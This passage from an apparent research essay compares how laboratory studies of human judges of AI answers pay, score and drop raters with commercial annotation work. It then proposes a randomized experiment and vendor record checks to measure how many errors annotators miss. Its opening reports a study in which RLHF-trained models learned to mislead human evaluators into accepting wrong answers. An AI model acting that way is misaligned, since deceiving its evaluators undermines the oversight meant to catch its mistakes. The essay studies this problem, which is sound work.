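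Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people for each model answer they judged, and more for correct judgments. People accepted the model's wrong answers more often after it was trained with RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to be misleading. People found about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms. The paper's account of its data collection describes the tasks in detail but not the pay.

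The newer studies include some unusual pay terms. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) gave three students a $75 gift card each for judging whether thousands of model answers were correct, and they mostly agreed with one another and with an AI judge. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) paid people on Prolific $4 to choose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs, to check whether an AI judge shared their preferences. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) concerns debates and essays by people, not models, but it is a rare case of researchers paying judges to agree with the majority.

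In the table, a dash means that the researchers' account of the judging doesn't mention the term.

| Study | Basis of pay | Bonus | Feedback | Effect on later work | Whether researchers knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | — | — | — | — | For planted flaws |
| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour | None | Right answer after each question | — | Yes |
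| Parrish and colleagues, arguments only | $0.15 per question | $0.40 per right answer | Immediate | Removal for scoring below 60% on check questions | Yes |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counterarguments | — | From +$0.60 to −$0.60 per question | Bonus shown after each question | Best 16 of 32 kept after a pilot | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly | None, but a leaderboard | Right answer after each debate | — | Yes |
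| Khan and colleagues | $35 an hour | None | Right answers during training only | 21 of 30 kept, based on agreement and written explanations | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Per judgment: at least $1.50 for reading, $1 for code | Up to $3 in total for reading, $9 for code | — | 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers kept after training | Yes |
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | $75 for about six hours | None | — | — | Yes |
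| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | $4 per survey | $1 for passing two attention checks | — | — | No |
| *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* | — | For spotting an insincere debater and for agreeing with the majority on the best argument | — | — | Only who was insincere |

### How closely the terms match commercial work

None of these ten laboratory studies combined a piece rate, an agreement score and a threat of removal, though several used one or two of the three. This partly supports the common criticism that laboratory studies don't reproduce the terms of commercial labeling.

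Of the ten studies, Parrish and colleagues' first study and Wen and colleagues' study clearly paid by the piece, and both added a bonus for accuracy. Two used agreement, but only the study of human debates paid for it. Four dropped people who did poorly, but only one of these describes a threat of removal that lasted through the main experiment. In that study, about one question in ten was a check question with an easy answer, and 6.2% of workers lost access to the task by missing too many. The ten studies are too few and too varied to show how common such terms are across the field.

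Laboratory studies sometimes pay raters on a quite realistic basis. Most advertised labeling jobs now pay by the hour, and Bowman and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both paid hourly through companies that sell labeling. Khan and colleagues also came closest to commercial quality control. After a week of training and a week of testing, they dropped judges whose agreement with the group was in the bottom quarter or whose written explanations were poor. They don't mention telling judges about these criteria in advance, so the judges may have had no reason to guess what others would choose. Judges weren't penalized for unpopular answers once the main experiment began.

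Khan and colleagues later compared the agreement scores with accuracy and found that the two ranked the judges very similarly, which is some evidence in favor of agreement scores. However, they had selected questions that everyone with unlimited time to read the story had answered correctly, and agreement tends to work well when careful people reach the same answer. Agreement might have ranked the judges quite differently from accuracy on pairs with an error that most of them missed.

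Researchers usually know the right answer, which may be the biggest difference from commercial work. They can therefore pay for accuracy, which a vendor can do only on gold questions or seeded errors. Other recent studies also rely on known answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered 72 questions, and their accuracy rose from 56% to 69% after they consulted a language model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it and were generally more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

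For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI work from people with experience in the relevant job, who rated 60% of the work good enough to use without edits. The study had no answer key, so nobody knows how much of the accepted work contained errors that the raters missed. The scale also asked how a hypothetical manager would view the work. A rater who noticed an error but thought a manager wouldn't could reasonably give a high rating, so the question encouraged some conformity.

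### What the bonuses reward

A bonus for correct answers doesn't necessarily make careful work pay better than guessing. Parrish and colleagues estimate that a worker who spent 90 seconds on each question and got 65% right would earn $16.40 an hour. But workers could submit an answer at any time, and someone who guessed after 10 seconds would average 35 cents a question, or $126 an hour if the questions didn't run out. The check questions gave workers a better reason not to guess than the bonus did. The 60% threshold first applied after five check questions, and a guesser had a 50% chance of being below it at that point.

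The reading task that Wen and colleagues used had a similar weakness. It paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so someone who flipped a coin would average $2.25 and someone who was right 80% of the time would average $2.70. If the careful evaluator took the full three minutes and the guesser took 30 seconds, the extra two and a half minutes would earn 45 cents, or $10.80 an hour. The researchers assigned the questions, so guessing would have done more to save time than to raise earnings. They also required a written reason, and during training they dropped people who simply agreed with the model.

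For programming, the payment encouraged people to claim certainty. A judgment made with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if not. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting that she was unsure. Wen and colleagues designed the payment to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. The scheme would suit a vendor poorly, because a vendor could use "unsure" labels to decide which pairs to send to an expert.

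In their follow-up study, Parrish and colleagues instead paid judges for abstaining. At first, abstaining had the higher expected bonus when a judge was less than 60% sure of her answer. Judges abstained less than the researchers wanted, and several said in a survey that they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The researchers then changed the bonuses to raise the threshold from 60% to 75%, explained the change to the judges, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

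Among judges who had read the first arguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 26% under the new terms. Wrong answers fell from 20% to 13%, but right answers also fell, from 73% to 61%. Accuracy on the questions they answered didn't change significantly. The promise may have contributed as much as the money to the rise in abstentions, since a judge who feared losing the work had a reason to answer every time.

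Flat pay can also encourage speed. The students in *Flaw or Artifact?* each made 3,600 judgments in about six hours, or one every six seconds. They received $75 for the whole batch, so finishing in five hours would have raised their hourly pay from $12.50 to $15. Six seconds may well be enough to compare a short answer with the correct one. But if the students had needed to look up facts, flat pay would have given them a reason to skip that step.

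### Why laboratory studies could understate missed errors

Laboratory raters may be more careful than commercial annotators. Some earn a bonus for finding the truth, while an annotator with an agreement score can lose points for finding it when other annotators miss it. Some also see the right answer after each question, so they can learn from their mistakes, whereas an annotator who is never told that she missed a wrong date can't learn from that mistake. In Michael and colleagues' study, six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, who presumably cared about the work more than most people would.

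Errors are also much more common in the laboratory. Wen and colleagues chose most of their sample so that half the model's answers were wrong. When Michael and colleagues gave a judge only one adviser, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A person who expects half the answers to be wrong has much more reason to keep looking for errors than an annotator who seldom meets a decisive one.

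Even with these advantages, laboratory raters cut corners. Michael and colleagues found that in debates where judges chose wrongly, 38% of the judgments overlooked a clear argument for the right answer, and 25% came after only one round. The scoring rule deducted a little for each extra round to discourage needlessly long debates. The researchers suspect that judges also wanted to avoid the time and effort of another round, even though they were paid by the hour. One remedy they suggest is a stronger incentive to be correct. An annotator who isn't paid for the extra time would have even more reason to stop early.

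### Why they could overstate missed errors

Commercial annotators also have advantages that laboratory raters lack. They may have months of practice, training in the subject and a job they could lose. NVIDIA's annotators could use a search engine. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and disabled copying so that programmers couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Judges could look at the story for only 90 seconds in Parrish and colleagues' first study and five minutes per judgment in their second. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges couldn't read the story at all. These limits make sense for studying people who know less than the model, but they make errors harder to find than they would be for an annotator who has an hour and can search the web.

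Some studies also exclude the people a vendor would most like to keep. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one participant did far better than the others without help. On the reading questions, that person scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. A vendor would probably have promoted both high scorers to reviewers, but the researchers left them out of the results because they wanted to study people who needed the chatbot's help.

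Experienced people can still miss errors, as OpenAI's contractors did with many planted bugs. But a vendor can also have a reviewer check the work, who will catch some of what the annotator misses. Most laboratory error rates describe one person judging alone. When Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four people who had used the chatbot, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy on the reading questions rose from 77% to 86%.

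Crowd workers on flat pay can still lose future work if their submissions are rejected. *STATe-of-Thoughts* required workers to have an approval rating of at least 99% on Prolific. Someone with 297 approved submissions and three rejections has exactly 99%, and one more rejection would shut her out of similar studies. This is the same implicit performance pay that Ho and colleagues found among proofreaders. Workers therefore already fear consequences under flat pay, and a commercial contract changes what those consequences are and how much workers could lose.

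The direction of the bias in laboratory error rates probably depends on the kind of mistake. Laboratory studies that pay accuracy bonuses probably understate how often commercial annotators miss mistakes that anyone could catch with a few extra minutes of checking, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation. Studies of students and crowd workers probably overstate how often specialists miss mistakes that take expertise to find, such as a flaw in a tax calculation or a proof. No study has measured either bias, so nobody knows how much to adjust a laboratory error rate.

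Differences within a study are somewhat safer to apply to commercial work than its error rates. Wen and colleagues used the same pay for judging answers from before and after RLHF, so pay alone can't explain why people accepted more wrong answers afterward, though different pay might have made the increase larger or smaller. In Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, arguments seemed slightly harmful under the first bonus scheme but not under the second, although the difference could be due to chance.

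### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test pay and scoring together by randomly assigning working annotators to one of six groups. Half would earn $30 an hour and half $4 per pair, which is the same hourly rate if a pair takes eight minutes. Within each half, a third would receive no score, a third a weekly score for agreeing with their peers, and a third a weekly score for naming seeded errors. Everyone would have the same instructions, a search engine and the same mix of pairs.

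The scores need consequences, or annotators could ignore them. In each scored group, the researchers could offer another month's work to the half with the best scores. In the unscored groups, they could offer it to a randomly chosen half. Everyone would then have the same overall chance of more work, but only scored annotators could improve theirs. The experiment should last several weeks, because annotators need time to learn which answers raise their scores.

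All six groups would also judge pairs with subtle errors that never count toward anyone's score, and the researchers would use these pairs to measure how often annotators find errors. If they used the scored errors instead, annotators with a seeded-error score might do well only because they had learned to look for that type of error. The researchers would count an error as found if the annotator named it in her explanation, and they would also count false reports on pairs without errors.

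Suppose annotators find 30% of the errors in one group, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20% in another. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of judgments needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} + 0.84\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8}\right)^2}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 293$$

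Here 0.25 is the average of the two rates. The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but careful people will tend to find more errors than careless ones. If each person judges 20 planted pairs and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to 850. That is about 43 people per group and 258 in all. If the correlation were 0.3, each group would need about 99 people.

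The cost depends mostly on how rare the errors are. If the 20 measured errors appear among 100 pairs, each person works for about 13 hours, and wages come to roughly $103,000. If they appear among 400 pairs, wages come to about $413,000. The 400-pair version is more realistic, since annotators who see an error in one in five pairs will probably keep looking for them. Even the higher figure is less than the roughly $500,000 a lab pays for a small data contract.

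The table shows five possible results. Each cell gives the percentages of errors found with no score, with an agreement score and with a seeded-error score, in that order.

| Hourly pay | Piece rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 20, 20, 20 | Annotators check less when the extra time is unpaid |
| 30, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 30 | Agreement scores discourage looking for errors or reporting them |
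| 30, 30, 30 | 20, 20, 30 | Piece rates do harm unless someone checks for errors |
| 30, 30, 45 | 30, 30, 45 | Annotators can find more errors but usually have no reason to |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 | The terms matter little, or the errors are too hard to find |

If agreement scores lowered the rate at which annotators reported planted errors, the researchers would still need to know whether annotators had overlooked the errors or noticed them without reporting them. Once the scores were final, the researchers could show each annotator some of her planted pairs again and pay her for every error she named within 20 seconds. That is too short to look anything up, so an annotator who could name the error had probably noticed it the first time. Records of her searches would provide a further check.

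If the contract terms made no difference, the researchers could offer a separate group $20 for each error found, with no time limit. If that group also found only 30%, the errors would be too hard for most annotators to find, and changing the pay wouldn't help. If it found 60%, the annotators in the main experiment could have done better, but none of the six contracts gave them enough reason to. The experiment could also miss a small effect, because with 43 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points.

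The third pattern in the table would be the hardest to confirm, because it depends on whether the effect of a piece rate changes with the type of score. Detecting a 10-point change in that effect would take roughly twice as many people per group. The researchers should also decide in advance which comparisons matter most, because six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons and one could easily look significant by chance.

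A seventh group could work under typical laboratory conditions, with a bonus for each correct choice and the right answer shown after every pair. Comparing it with the other six would show how much the results of laboratory studies depend on this pay and feedback. If this group found 45% of the errors while annotators on a piece rate and an agreement score found 20%, a lab could no longer assume that its vendor's annotators catch errors as often as study participants do.

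### What a vendor could learn from its own records

Vendors already hold some of this evidence. In one of the cheapest tests, an expert would check 200 pairs on which one annotator disagreed with everyone else. If the lone annotator had found a real error in 30 of them, those annotators would have lost points for correct reports. The vendor could then see whether they disagreed less often in the following weeks. It would need to compare them with people who had reported similar errors without losing points, because most annotators may come to disagree less as they learn the instructions.

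Reviewers' comments are another source. If a vendor counted the reasons for 1,000 rejections and found that 600 concerned short explanations and only 20 concerned factual errors, it would know what its annotators had learned to worry about. It could also give reviewers finished tasks with known errors and measure the share they notice, which largely determines whether annotators earn more by reading quickly.

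Time records could show how a maximum paid time affects annotators' work. With a 30-minute maximum, a cluster of tasks submitted after 28 or 29 minutes would suggest that annotators stop because of the maximum. To find out whether stopping harms the labels, the vendor would have to check those tasks for missed errors and compare them with similar pairs from a project without a maximum. Comparing them with tasks that took 15 minutes would be misleading, because pairs that take longer are usually harder. The records will be wrong if annotators switch off the timer and keep working, as some of Mercor's did.

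Pay changes are hard to interpret as natural experiments. When Mercor cut the pay for tagging videos, it could have compared work done before and after the cut. But the people who accepted the lower rate may have differed from those who left, and some of them may have worked less carefully out of resentment. On many other projects, the instructions change at the same time as the pay.

A vendor could avoid most of these problems by introducing its next change in terms to a random half of its annotators a month before the rest. It would already be paying for the labels, so the main extra cost would be the planted errors. At the earlier estimate of $30 each, 200 of them would cost $6,000. A vendor may not want to publish the result, since a customer who learned that annotators had missed 80% of the planted errors could ask for a lower price. A lab could get around this by writing the test into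 its contract and planting the errors itself.
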